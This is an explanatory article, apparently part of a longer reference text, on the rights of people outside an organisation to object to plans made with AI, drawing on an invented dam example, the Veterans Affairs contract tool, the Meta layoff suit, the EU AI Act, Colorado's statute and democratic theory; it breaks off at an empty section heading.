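# Who outside an organisation may object to a plan made with AI

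## Plans, operators and the people outside the decision

A right to object is a recognised way for people outside an organisation to challenge a plan it made with the help of an AI system. Such a plan may cover which jobs or grants to cut, which sites to close or where to build. The people harmed most often neither run the system nor chose to use it. Any rights they have are scattered across employment law, environmental law, administrative law, treaties and, more recently, statutes on AI.

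Plans made with AI are no longer rare. More than half of the top executives in a 2026 survey by the consultancy Capgemini used AI to support their decisions, according to Poland Insight's *AI Is Quietly Reshaping How Top Executives Make Decisions*. One in six used it at every stage of developing a strategy. Capgemini's report puts that share at 35% within three years, though Capgemini sells AI services and so has some reason to be optimistic.

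### Operator, plan, third party, standing

The operator is the organisation that uses an AI system to make a plan and has the power to carry it out. It may be a company, a ministry or a hospital, and it need not have built the system. The nearest term in the European Union's AI Act is "deployer", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority. The Act also uses the word "operator", but its definition includes manufacturers, importers and distributors as well.

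An AI-driven plan is a course of action for an organisation that an AI system drafted, ranked or recommended, even if a person approved it, as usually happens. In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs was preparing to cancel contracts with private suppliers. ProPublica reported that June that an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool to find inessential contracts. The engineer had no health care or government experience. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts but misread many, valuing more than a thousand at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. In a March press release, quoted in a Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee document, the department had said its own expert staff could stop any cancellation they thought would harm veterans' care. That is a real safeguard if staff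 felt free to use it. But a plan is still AI-driven if a tool draws up the list and people can only remove items from it. This was also the case when US officials cancelled humanities grants in 2025 after screening them with ChatGPT.

A third party is a person, group or state that is affected by the plan but has no part in the operator's decision. Workers are third parties in this sense because they belong to the organisation but do not make the decision. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, use a wider category, "public stakeholders", which covers people outside an AI firm who are affected by its products, depend on them or simply have an interest in them. Their paper is about companies that develop AI, whereas an operator may only have bought it.

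Standing is the recognised right to bring an objection that some body must hear. That body may be a regulator, a planning authority or a court. Courts have the most developed rules on standing, and these tend to be strict. *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a 2020 report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that a person who sues for compensation must typically allege harm to themselves. Chinese law allows a suit against a public authority by the target of its decision or by others with a legal interest in it. In *Case 6 Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (2026), Xixin Wang applies that test to an association that objects to a repayment order against one man, and concludes that the association fails it.

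### An invented example: the dam plan

An imaginary company runs a chain of dams on a river that rises in snowy mountains and later crosses a border. The directors ask an AI planner for a five-year plan. The planner recommends holding back more of the spring meltwater so that the company can generate and sell more power in winter, when prices are high. It also recommends cutting 120 of the company's 400 maintenance jobs. The directors read the plan, change little and approve it.

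Farmers below the last dam then lose water in the weeks when their crops most need it. The 120 workers lose their jobs, leaving 280 to look after the same dams. The neighbouring country gets less water in spring and more in winter, on a timetable that suits another country's electricity market. All this can happen even if the planner makes no mistakes and its forecasts are all right. Households that heat with electricity may be glad of the result.

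### Decisions about a person and plans that name nobody

Much of the writing on how to challenge AI is about the subject of a decision, such as someone refused a loan, a job or a benefit, rather than people outside it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), for example, defines contestability as providing information that the subject of a decision can use as "a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked", and it focuses on individuals who have received an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual explanation tells them what would have had to be different, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been slightly higher.

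That sort of explanation is of little use to a farmer below the dams, because the planner had no data on the farmer and probably no single fact about one farm would have changed its recommendation. The farmer objects to the forecast of the river's flow, the weight the planner put on winter revenue, or the whole idea of running a river for profit.

American constitutional law made a similar distinction long before computers. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that certain Denver taxpayers must have a chance to be heard before a tax on them became final. They were few, and the tax fell on each of them for individual reasons. Seven years later, in the *Bi-Metallic* case, the court rejected a property owner's complaint about having no hearing before the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. Justice Holmes, writing for the court, accepted that general measures can hurt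 individuals "sometimes to the point of ruin", but thought it impracticable to give everyone a direct voice. He held that these people are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule".

The point about practicality applies fairly well to the dams, since a river valley may hold thousands of farmers. The point about political power applies poorly, because the farmers' power to vote for a government that might regulate the company is remote, and people across the border don't have it.

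The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets an individual "subject to a decision" based on the output of a listed high-risk system demand an explanation from the deployer. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Employment is one of the listed fields, so a maintenance worker whom an AI system picked for dismissal could have a claim to an explanation. The farmers are not subject to any decision in that sense. Even if they were, the right does not cover AI systems used as safety components in water and electricity supply, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide to the Act. The worker may also have to wait, because the rules for listed high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

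During negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed defining an "affected person" as any natural person or group of persons affected by an AI system (Digital Policy Alert reproduces the wording). The final Act has 68 definitions, but none of "affected person".

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, does define "affected person", separately from "user". According to a summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, an affected person is someone whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects. The law's list of high-impact uses includes energy supply and drinking water production, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The definition suits the farmers better because it doesn't require a decision about them personally. They would still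 have to present a lost harvest as a matter of safety or fundamental rights, which may not be convincing.

British policy has the broadest language on who may object. A 2023 government white paper set out the principle that "impacted third parties", as well as users, should be able to contest a harmful AI outcome where appropriate. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, point out that the government's first guidance to regulators, in February 2024, offered notably fewer technical standards and worked examples for this principle than for the others.

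A single plan can produce both kinds of grievance. In May 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Fortune (2026) reported in July that 26 employees had sued, alleging that the company used AI to select people and that the selection fell disproportionately on those who had taken medical, parental or family leave. According to the Reuters reporter Daniel Wiessner, the plaintiffs say the selection relied on factors such as productivity and how heavily each employee used AI tools. These allegations concern how Meta chose whom to lay off, but even a flawless method would have left about 8,000 people without jobs. In the dam company, likewise, each of the 120 can object to being chosen, while the 280 who stay and the farmers can object only to the plan itself.

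*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, found that when a system harms identifiable people, they are usually the ones who start the dispute. Unions and professional associations often object before any immediate harm occurs. A dispute that begins with one unfair decision typically widens to include the design of the system and the practices of the organisation behind it.

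### What an outsider may be able to do

Suppose the farmers do have some recognised right against the dam company. It could be any of these, or several at once.

| Power | What the farmers get | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | News of the plan, and perhaps of the AI planner's part in it | The whole decision |
| Comment | A hearing before the directors decide | The decision, including the freedom to disregard what it heard |
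| Reasons | An account of why winter power outweighed spring water | The decision, which it now has to defend |
| Delay | Time, while a court or agency looks at the plan | The plan, later and probably at a higher cost |
| Compensation | Money for lost harvests | The plan, at a price |
| Veto | A power to refuse that the company cannot override alone | Whatever it can get the farmers, or some higher authority, to accept |

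Notice and comment together make up consultation, a duty to inform affected people and hear them before deciding. An impact assessment, a written study of the plan's likely effects completed before approval, can give them something definite to comment on. Consultation leaves the decision with the operator, and critics have complained about this for decades. Cohen and Suzor draw on Sherry Arnstein, who observed in a 1969 essay on citizen participation that the powerful keep the "right to judge the legitimacy or feasibility" of the advice they receive. Cohen and Suzor add that technology firms often consult on narrow pieces of a product after settling the larger questions. The dam company could sincerely consult the farmers about which week in May to release some water without ever asking how much it should release.

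An institution's powers may vary by subject. A works council, which employees elect, is the usual example. The employer must inform it of some matters, consult it on others and reach agreement with it on a few.

An outsider who has reasons to object to a plan can properly contest it, which means challenging it and getting an answer. Halting a plan means stopping the operator from carrying it out, temporarily or permanently. People may be able to contest a plan without being able to halt it, as is now the case for the Meta employees. They asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the layoffs until the case ended. Judge William Orrick refused them a temporary restraining order, a shorter emergency measure, so the company was free to proceed, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. The court has not yet ruled on whether the selection of employees for layoffs was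 unlawful.

Compensation doesn't fit neatly in the table because it gives a farmer no say in the plan, though the farmer may well prefer it to a hearing. It influences the operator through cost, since a company that has to pay for every ruined crop may find that the water was worth more in the fields than in the turbines. Money is also only one form of redress. Pi and Proctor, following UN human rights guidance, also list restitution, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition. For the neighbouring country, a binding promise about next spring's water might matter more than payment for last spring's losses.

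A formally stronger power to object does not always have more effect. A neighbouring state could hold a veto under a treaty but hear of the plan too late to use it. Someone who can only delay a plan by eight months could remove most of its value if it depends on the coming winter.

### What any right to object has to settle

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists what a working challenge process requires: clear eligibility, notice in plain language, an impartial review within a set time, and a remedy that corrects the fault. Pi and Proctor divide the process into four steps: starting it, finding the right avenue, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. Both accounts best fit someone like the refused applicant, who speaks for one person and complains after the event. An objection to a plan can come before any harm has happened, and may have to be made on behalf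 of a whole valley. Anyone drafting a right to object to the dam plan would therefore have to settle five things.

People affected by a plan may not learn that AI helped make it, or even that the plan exists. The company might publish a new release schedule without mentioning the planner, or publish nothing and leave farmers to find out when the river's flow changes. In the veterans' case, the AI tool's role in choosing contracts was not disclosed, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, and reporters had to obtain the code to examine it. By then the department had cancelled about 600 contracts, covering work from gene-sequencing devices for cancer research to tools for improving nursing care. The contracts named the suppliers but not the patients who stood to lose from the cuts.

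The farmer with a dry field is clearly entitled to object to the plan. It is harder to decide whether the merchant who sells that farmer seed is also entitled to object, or an environmental association with members in the capital.

The maintenance workers may have a union to speak for them, but the farmers may have nothing in common except the river. The large farms, which have their own wells, may be ready to settle on terms that would put the small ones out of business.

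Pi and Proctor sort the avenues for objecting into courts, public bodies such as regulators and ombudsmen, and the company's own complaints procedure. The choice of avenue largely determines what the objectors can argue. Under the AI Act, for instance, individuals and groups can complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement of the Act, but that will not help the farmers if the dam plan is lawful, even if it would ruin them. The neighbouring government will want a forum that does not belong to the country where the company has its seat.

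A successful objection can have different effects. If the farmers win in March, the company might have to open the gates that spring, study the river again, pay for the harvest, or only write them a letter explaining why it will carry on.

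## Why outsiders might be owed a say, and why they might not

The simplest argument for giving the farmers below the dams a say is that the plan affects them. Political theorists call the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law and note that many credit its modern form to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he began to doubt it almost immediately. If people should take part in every government whose decisions affect them, then perhaps Latin Americans should vote in US elections, as a friend of Dahl's from the region had half-seriously proposed.

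Democratic theory needs some principle of this kind because a vote cannot settle who may vote, since somebody would first have to decide who votes on that. Existing borders are a poor substitute. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast opposite Copenhagen. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament. Danes had hardly any democratic influence over it, although all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of the plant. The country downstream of the dams is in much the same position as Denmark.

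### From the affected to nearly everyone

The political theorist Robert Goodin took the principle to its logical conclusion in a 2007 paper, and *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out the reasoning. If only people whose situation a decision actually changes may take part in it, then who may take part depends on what is decided. The farmers lose their spring water if the dam company adopts the plan, but nothing changes for them if it keeps its old schedule. The rule would therefore admit the farmers only after the directors had decided against them.

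Goodin's solution was to include everyone a decision could possibly affect. But a company could always spend its money or time on something else, so almost any choice it makes might benefit or harm almost anyone. Goodin accepted that, in principle, "virtually everyone" should therefore have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Since that is unworkable, Goodin proposed looking for the nearest workable arrangement.

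Lagerspetz objects that this defeats the purpose of the principle, which people took up as a way to draw boundaries, because Goodin's ideal has none. Choosing the arrangement nearest to that ideal doesn't help much either. If the whole world cannot vote on the dam plan, it does not follow that the whole country should, since the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

Arrhenius has the better answer to the circularity, which is to base a group's claim on how much the options differ for that group. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to group X and -10 to group Y, while another is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy is chosen, so its claim does not depend on the result. People for whom the options are equally good have no claim, and remote possibilities count only in proportion to their probability.

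One weakness remains when the decision is about a plan, because somebody has to draw up the options. If the planner offers the directors two schedules that both leave the fields dry, the farmers have nothing at stake in the choice between them. A useful right to object would have to cover the list of options as well as the final choice.

The principle also covers people who seem to have no claim. A rival power company would lose winter customers under the dam plan, but few people would give it a say. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her choice matters greatly to all of them, yet they get no vote on it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* also objects that arguments from the principle don't make clear what is wrong with merely being affected.

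Arrhenius replies that influence need not mean a vote. The woman has a veto, and the suitors may send flowers and poems, which she may ignore. This reply preserves the principle but makes it less specific. The principle still shows that the farmers should have some influence, but not whether that means a veto or only the right to send a letter.

### Counting coercion, or weighing stakes

One way to narrow the principle is to count only people the decision-maker can compel. Olympe de Gouges argued along these lines during the French Revolution, saying that if the state could execute women, they should be able to enter the legislature. The dam company cannot order the farmers to do anything, so on this view the farmers have no claim against it. Its workers come closer to qualifying because they take its orders.

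Even for governments, the coercion test is less clear-cut than it looks. Arrhenius points out that anyone who went to South Africa and broke its laws would be liable to prosecution, so in one sense those laws bind everybody. Goodin, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), edited by Fung and Gray, adds that states claim a right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that the test works best as one part of the all-affected principle. Its main fault in the case of the dams is that a company can ruin people without giving them any orders.

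Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, keep the wider principle but argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. By a stake they mean an effect on how well someone's life goes, financially or otherwise. Strong feelings alone don't entitle anyone to more power. Neither does expertise, so a company with better forecasts may persuade more people but gets no larger vote.

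They back this with a short theorem. Take two options, x and y, and let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under x. A function f makes a given gain count for more when the person starts with less. Each person's vote then has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

which is what that person stands to gain or lose. If everyone votes according to their interests, x wins exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over all the voters is greater than the sum of f(I(y)). The weighted vote picks the option that does more good overall, with some priority for the worst off.

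Suppose the dam plan benefits 1,000 electricity customers by one unit each and harms 100 farmers by 20 units each. The plan wins by 1,000 to 100 if votes are equal, but loses by 2,000 to 1,000 if they are weighted, leaving aside the priority for the worst off.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still have reason to vote when the stakes are known, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This is a good argument for many public decisions, but a weaker one in the case of a farmer about to lose water. The hard part in that case is measuring the loss, which the company has a reason to understate and the farmer has a reason to exaggerate.

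In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that could avoid some of this measuring. Everyone gets the same total voting power and uses it on the decisions they care about most. But the scheme would need a long series of decisions under one system, and the farmers face a single plan by one company.

Weighting is more useful as a rough guide to how strong a right should be. Brighouse and Fleurbaey care more about the link between power and stakes than about exact proportions. A farmer who could lose the whole harvest has a better claim to delay the plan than the merchant who would sell that farmer less seed. Weighting also helps stop people with little at stake from outvoting those with more. Lagerspetz imagines a vote that matters to 1,000 people but is also open to a million others. Goodin had argued that the million would vote more or less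 at random and cancel one another out, but Lagerspetz replies that people often vote from prejudice or a wish to run other people's lives.

### Power that has to face a challenge

The philosopher Philip Pettit focuses on power rather than effects. He argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. Elections help, but a majority may overlook harm to a few, so people also need courts, ombudsmen and similar bodies through which they can challenge decisions that ignore their interests. On this view, the farmers have a complaint even in a year when the company releases plenty of water, because they depend on its goodwill.

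This fits a right to object better than the all-affected principle does, because the company doesn't have to give everyone in a river valley a vote before its directors can meet. The company makes the decision, and the people who live with the result can hold it to account for what it did.

Cohen and Suzor extend the argument to AI firms, which often promise to serve the public interest. People disagree about what that interest is, and a firm that runs its own consultation has little reason to act on unwelcome answers. Cohen and Suzor set three conditions for real contestability.

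People must be able to organise, but most existing ways to challenge an AI system handle only individual complaints. Power must also be divided so that auditors, safety staff, suppliers and public bodies can check one another. Outsiders need information that the firm does not control, for instance from independent audits, public incident reports or a right to request documents.

Their best example of several channels working together is robodebt, an unlawful Australian government scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. Direct complaints, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation and Senate inquiries helped expose it before a royal commission examined it. But a private dam company might face no ombudsman or parliamentary committee.

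Cohen and Suzor are wary of simply giving one body a veto, because someone who can block or dismiss others has little formal incentive to explain why. They cite the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in late 2023 without giving clear reasons. Pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. The episode suggests that a power to halt works badly without a duty to give reasons, though one boardroom dispute is weak evidence for a general rule.

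Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", which goes considerably further than a right of challenge. Communities would help to set the objectives, data practices and acceptable risks of systems that shape their lives. The farmers could then argue, before the planner produced any plan, about how much weight it should give to winter revenue. Mushkani and colleagues base their argument on treating AI as infrastructure, like a utility or a school system. That is plausible for a large model that much of society relies on, but harder to accept for one company's planning software. They also concede that people can be invited to participate without being given any real power.

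Some writers defend contestation by arguing that people accept power more readily when they can challenge it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that clear explanations and a chance to be heard make people more willing to accept even decisions that go against them. But acceptance is an unreliable standard, because appearances alone can increase it. The same paper reports a study in China in which the outward forms of law, without independent courts or guarantees of rights, made even online censorship seem more legitimate. An operator could conclude that it only needs to look open to challenge. Pettit's argument is harder to satisfy because it requires a challenge that can change something.

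### The case for leaving it to the operator

Defenders of the operator can accept much of this and still deny that outsiders should have a right to object to a particular plan. They argue that an elected legislature should decide how much water a river needs in May, because it can hear from both farmers and electricity customers and set a minimum flow for every dam. A right to object lets whoever is best organised reopen the question with each new plan.

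The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose chapter Fung and Gray summarise, argues that a group that shares values and priorities is entitled to govern itself, and that giving affected outsiders influence can undermine that. She thinks that corporations, like churches and universities, can be legitimately self-governing without being democratic. Having a say does not always protect people either. An Indigenous minority such as the Navajo may lack the votes to defend its interests, and might do better with firm rights.

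The appeal to legislatures has the same weakness as Justice Holmes's argument in *Bi-Metallic*, because people across the border have no vote. Terry Macdonald, another contributor, argues that governments in some supply chains are more beholden to companies than to their own citizens, and that affected residents should be able to bypass those governments. Someone must also be able to enforce firm rights. For example, a farmer with a legal right to spring water still needs standing to complain when the water doesn't arrive.

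Another defence is that liability already protects outsiders, since a company that must pay for ruined harvests has a reason to avoid ruining them. Cohen and Suzor explain why such suits often fail. Claimants must have a recognised legal ground and prove that the defendant caused the harm. In some places they must also show a concrete injury, which prevents them from suing early. Small expected damages also deter lawyers. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls part of this the threshold problem, where a harm is too small for any one person to justify the cost of a challenge, even when the total is large. The dam company could take a little from each of several thousand farms and never be sued. Whether money can replace consent is a separate question.

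The parties could instead bargain. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can negotiate without cost, they will put a resource to its most valuable use whoever holds the legal right to it. Suppose the spring water would earn the company €3 million in winter but is worth €5 million to the farmers. If the company holds the right, the farmers can pay it €4 million to release the water, and both sides gain. If the farmers hold the right, the company cannot offer enough to buy the water from them. The farmers use the water in both cases, but they pay for it only if the company holds the right.

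Coase knew that real bargaining takes time and money. Thousands of farmers would have to agree on a price and collect the money, and each would be better off if the others paid. Thomas Christiano, also in Fung and Gray's collection, adds that the side with more at stake usually has less bargaining power, because it has more to lose if talks fail. A worker with rent due needs the job more than the employer needs that worker. Bargaining therefore tends to give the least influence to the people Brighouse and Fleurbaey think should have the most.

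Delay is the operator's most practical complaint. A farmer who demands another year of study may lose nothing by it, while the company loses a winter's sales and its customers may pay more for heating. These losses grow if several groups can each block the plan. This is a serious argument against an open-ended power to halt the plan, but a much weaker one against a right to comment or to receive reasons by a fixed date. If the company goes ahead too quickly, any damage to the harvest falls on the farmer, not the directors.

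The operator's case is strong where the law already limits the harm, the people harmed can sue, and they are few enough to negotiate. A plan to close one site with a single large tenant might meet all three conditions, but the dam plan meets hardly any.

### Whether it matters that an AI wrote the plan

None of these arguments depends on who wrote the plan. If the directors had worked out the same schedule themselves, the same fields would go dry and the same 120 people would lose their jobs. A right that applied only to plans made with AI would protect one farmer and not another with the same losses. It would also give operators a reason to have an employee redraft the planner's work and present it as human work.

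Smuha agrees that the risks of AI are not unique, but argues that the features that make it useful, such as speed and scale, can also make those risks worse. An AI planner could revise the release schedule every week, too often for a consultation designed for five-year plans to keep up. If many dam companies bought the same planner, one bad assumption about snowmelt could dry out fields in a dozen valleys. Conventional software could cause similar trouble, so a rule about how often and how widely a plan changes might work better than a rule about AI.

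Opacity is a stronger reason to treat these plans differently. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* separates systems that are too complex to follow from systems that a company keeps secret, and notes that both leave people without reasons they can judge. Smuha adds that people may not notice the harm, or may be unable to prove what caused it. Human directors can be opaque too. But a board meeting can't be rerun, whereas farmers with access to the planner could run it again with less weight on winter revenue and see what changed. This is a reason to give access to whoever may object, rather than to let more people object.

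Smuha wants wider standing, including rights to information, participation and access to justice for people who cannot show individual harm. But the model is environmental law, which developed such rights to protect shared interests long before AI planning was a concern. The case for these rights depends on the kind of harm, so it would apply equally to a plan that people wrote.

Authorship makes the most difference to responsibility. Smuha observes that officials who sign off on a system's output may lack the knowledge to assess it, and that a thorough review can look like mere delay when the backlog is large. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns of "governance by no one". The dam directors may say that they followed the planner, while its supplier says that the company chose the goals. The law can still hold the company responsible, since only the company can open the gates. But the law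 cannot easily ensure that any director knows why the plan favours winter power over spring water. A farmer who asks may get an explanation that somebody wrote after the decision. This is a good reason to require operators to name a person who can defend an AI-driven plan, and to make that person answer questions before the water is released.

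## How affected people learn that a plan was made with AI

The farmers below the dams can question the company only if they know it has a plan. Knowing that an AI system drafted the plan also helps them, because then they know what to ask for.

People outside an organisation can learn that a plan was made with AI from a public register, a notice, an explanation they have asked for, or documents that come out in a lawsuit.

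### Public registers

A register is a public list of the AI systems that an organisation or a government uses. US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI uses since a federal order of December 2020. Some states keep lists too. Maryland's has 75 uses and Connecticut's has 31 systems, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American states govern AI.

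A register is most useful to someone who already suspects something and needs the name of a system to put in a complaint. But it lists systems rather than plans, so the farmers would not learn from an entry for reservoir planning software that the software had just recommended holding back the spring melt. These American lists also cover only public bodies, so a private dam company's software would not be on them.

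The EU's AI Act provides for a single public database, in which providers (the firms that develop AI systems and put them on the market) must register most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private companies need not. The database could therefore list a product without showing which companies use it.

A provider can also decide for itself that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to stop registering these systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration and shortened it. The provider no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds for the decision. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but outsiders who doubt it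 have less information to judge it by.

### A duty on an agency, or a right for a person

A rule that requires notice may still give the people it is meant to inform no right they can invoke. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish such a right from a duty on an agency, which the agency's superiors enforce. They suggest asking of any rule who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the decision. Many rules deal only with the first two.

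The study covers 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina and one from each of the others. A language model first sorted the text, and researchers checked the results. The researchers themselves judged which provisions were binding as of September 2026. They also interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards.

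A North Carolina document tells state agencies to keep inventories of AI systems and to give notice "to those who may be impacted", but it also says that it creates no enforceable right, so an official who never sends the notice may have to answer to a superior but not to the person who should have received it. Gaikwad and colleagues found nothing in force that gave people a specific right to learn that the state had used AI in a decision, to challenge its role or to have an AI error corrected.

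People refused public assistance in North Carolina can still use the ordinary appeal and see their case file, but they have little reason to question the role of an AI system they have never heard of. The strategic roadmap recommends telling benefits applicants about AI by March 2027. One council member said that the roadmap contains only recommendations, while the budget contains mandates.

Part of the explanation is that a governor can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. Two bills with enforcement provisions have been stuck in committee there since 2025. There is also a shortage of staff, and a complaints office needs more people than a list does. Gaikwad and colleagues worry that lists and roadmaps may win public trust before anyone has a way to object, though they have not shown that this happens.

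Nine insiders cannot speak for the residents, and one report per state is too little to show how common the pattern is outside North Carolina. The distinction is well supported because it comes from the wording of the rules. Duties that no outsider can enforce may also go undone. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

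### Notices to individuals

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued a memorandum that required federal agencies to notify people of certain uses of AI and to offer an opt-out, human review and an appeal. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. The new memorandum kept the inventories of AI uses, the appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out, so people now have to find out for themselves that AI played a part.

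Even the 2024 version would have done little for outsiders, because its notice of an adverse decision went only to the person the decision specifically concerned. A veteran whose hospital was about to lose a gene-sequencing contract would not have received a notice.

Colorado has put notice into a statute. It passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the requirements for risk assessment programmes and impact assessments, and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). It mostly keeps rights to information and review. It starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

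The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential government services. An operator must tell people before it uses an AI system to materially influence such a decision, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the operator has 30 days to give them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it.

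The person can then ask for the system's name and developer and the kinds of personal data it used. They can also correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but the operator has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The operator can withhold trade secrets as long as it says it is doing so. The law still applies when a manager signs the decision, if the system's ranking or recommendation affected the outcome.

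Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an operator 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature set aside only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post, although the law covers employers and lenders across the whole state.

Gaikwad and colleagues describe rights in statutes as slow to establish but durable, and rights in executive policy as quick to establish but easy to revoke. The federal memoranda fit this description, but Colorado's first law fits it poorly because the legislature repealed it before anyone could use it.

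### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not affected themselves. The farmer, the seed merchant and the environmental association could therefore all complain if they had such grounds. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not guarantee the complainant a remedy.

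Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the right to an explanation, gives more information to fewer people. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the decision using the system's output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has a separate rule for solely automated decisions.

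The Digital Omnibus postponed neither article. It delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out what their providers and deployers must do. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026.

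| Provision | Who benefits | Formal start date |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of listed high-risk systems (Article 49) | Anyone who looks | 2 August 2026 |
| Notice that a listed system is helping to decide about someone (Article 26) | The person decided about | 2 December 2027 |
| Complaint to an authority (Article 85) | Anyone | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | The person decided about | 2 August 2026 |

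Article 86 may not take effect in practice on its formal date, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. An employer could argue that no listed system counts as high-risk until December 2027. A dismissed worker could reply that legislators chose which articles to postpone and did not include Article 86. The text does not clearly settle the point, and the same doubt affects registration.

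Even if the worker is right, the employer does not yet have to tell anyone that it used such a system. The postponed sections also contain the duty to notify the workforce and some deployers' duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights. The provider does not yet have to supply the instructions that the employer would need to explain the system's output. For now, the right to an explanation mainly helps people who have found out some other way that the system was used.

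The amended Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the new start date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same, but private companies have no such deadline. If the dam company installs a system for ranking staff in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, its workers might never get an explanation under the Act.

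People can already complain under Article 85, but many of the duties they might complain about do not yet apply. Those in force include the bans on certain practices and, since August 2026, the transparency rules. The lawyer Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that these rules require an organisation to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. The dam company might therefore have to label a plan that it published straight from the planner. It could avoid the label by having someone edit the text, and no transparency rule requires it to publish the plan.

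### Explanations and trade secrets

An operator may refuse to explain a decision by claiming that the method is secret. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated them a poor risk. The customer asked under the GDPR how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

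The court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. It might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is much the same as a counterfactual explanation.

The court rejected any general rule that trade secrets defeat the request. A firm that claims a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible procedure that a legislature could copy for plans. Only the person whose data the firm used has this right.

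### Disclosure in litigation

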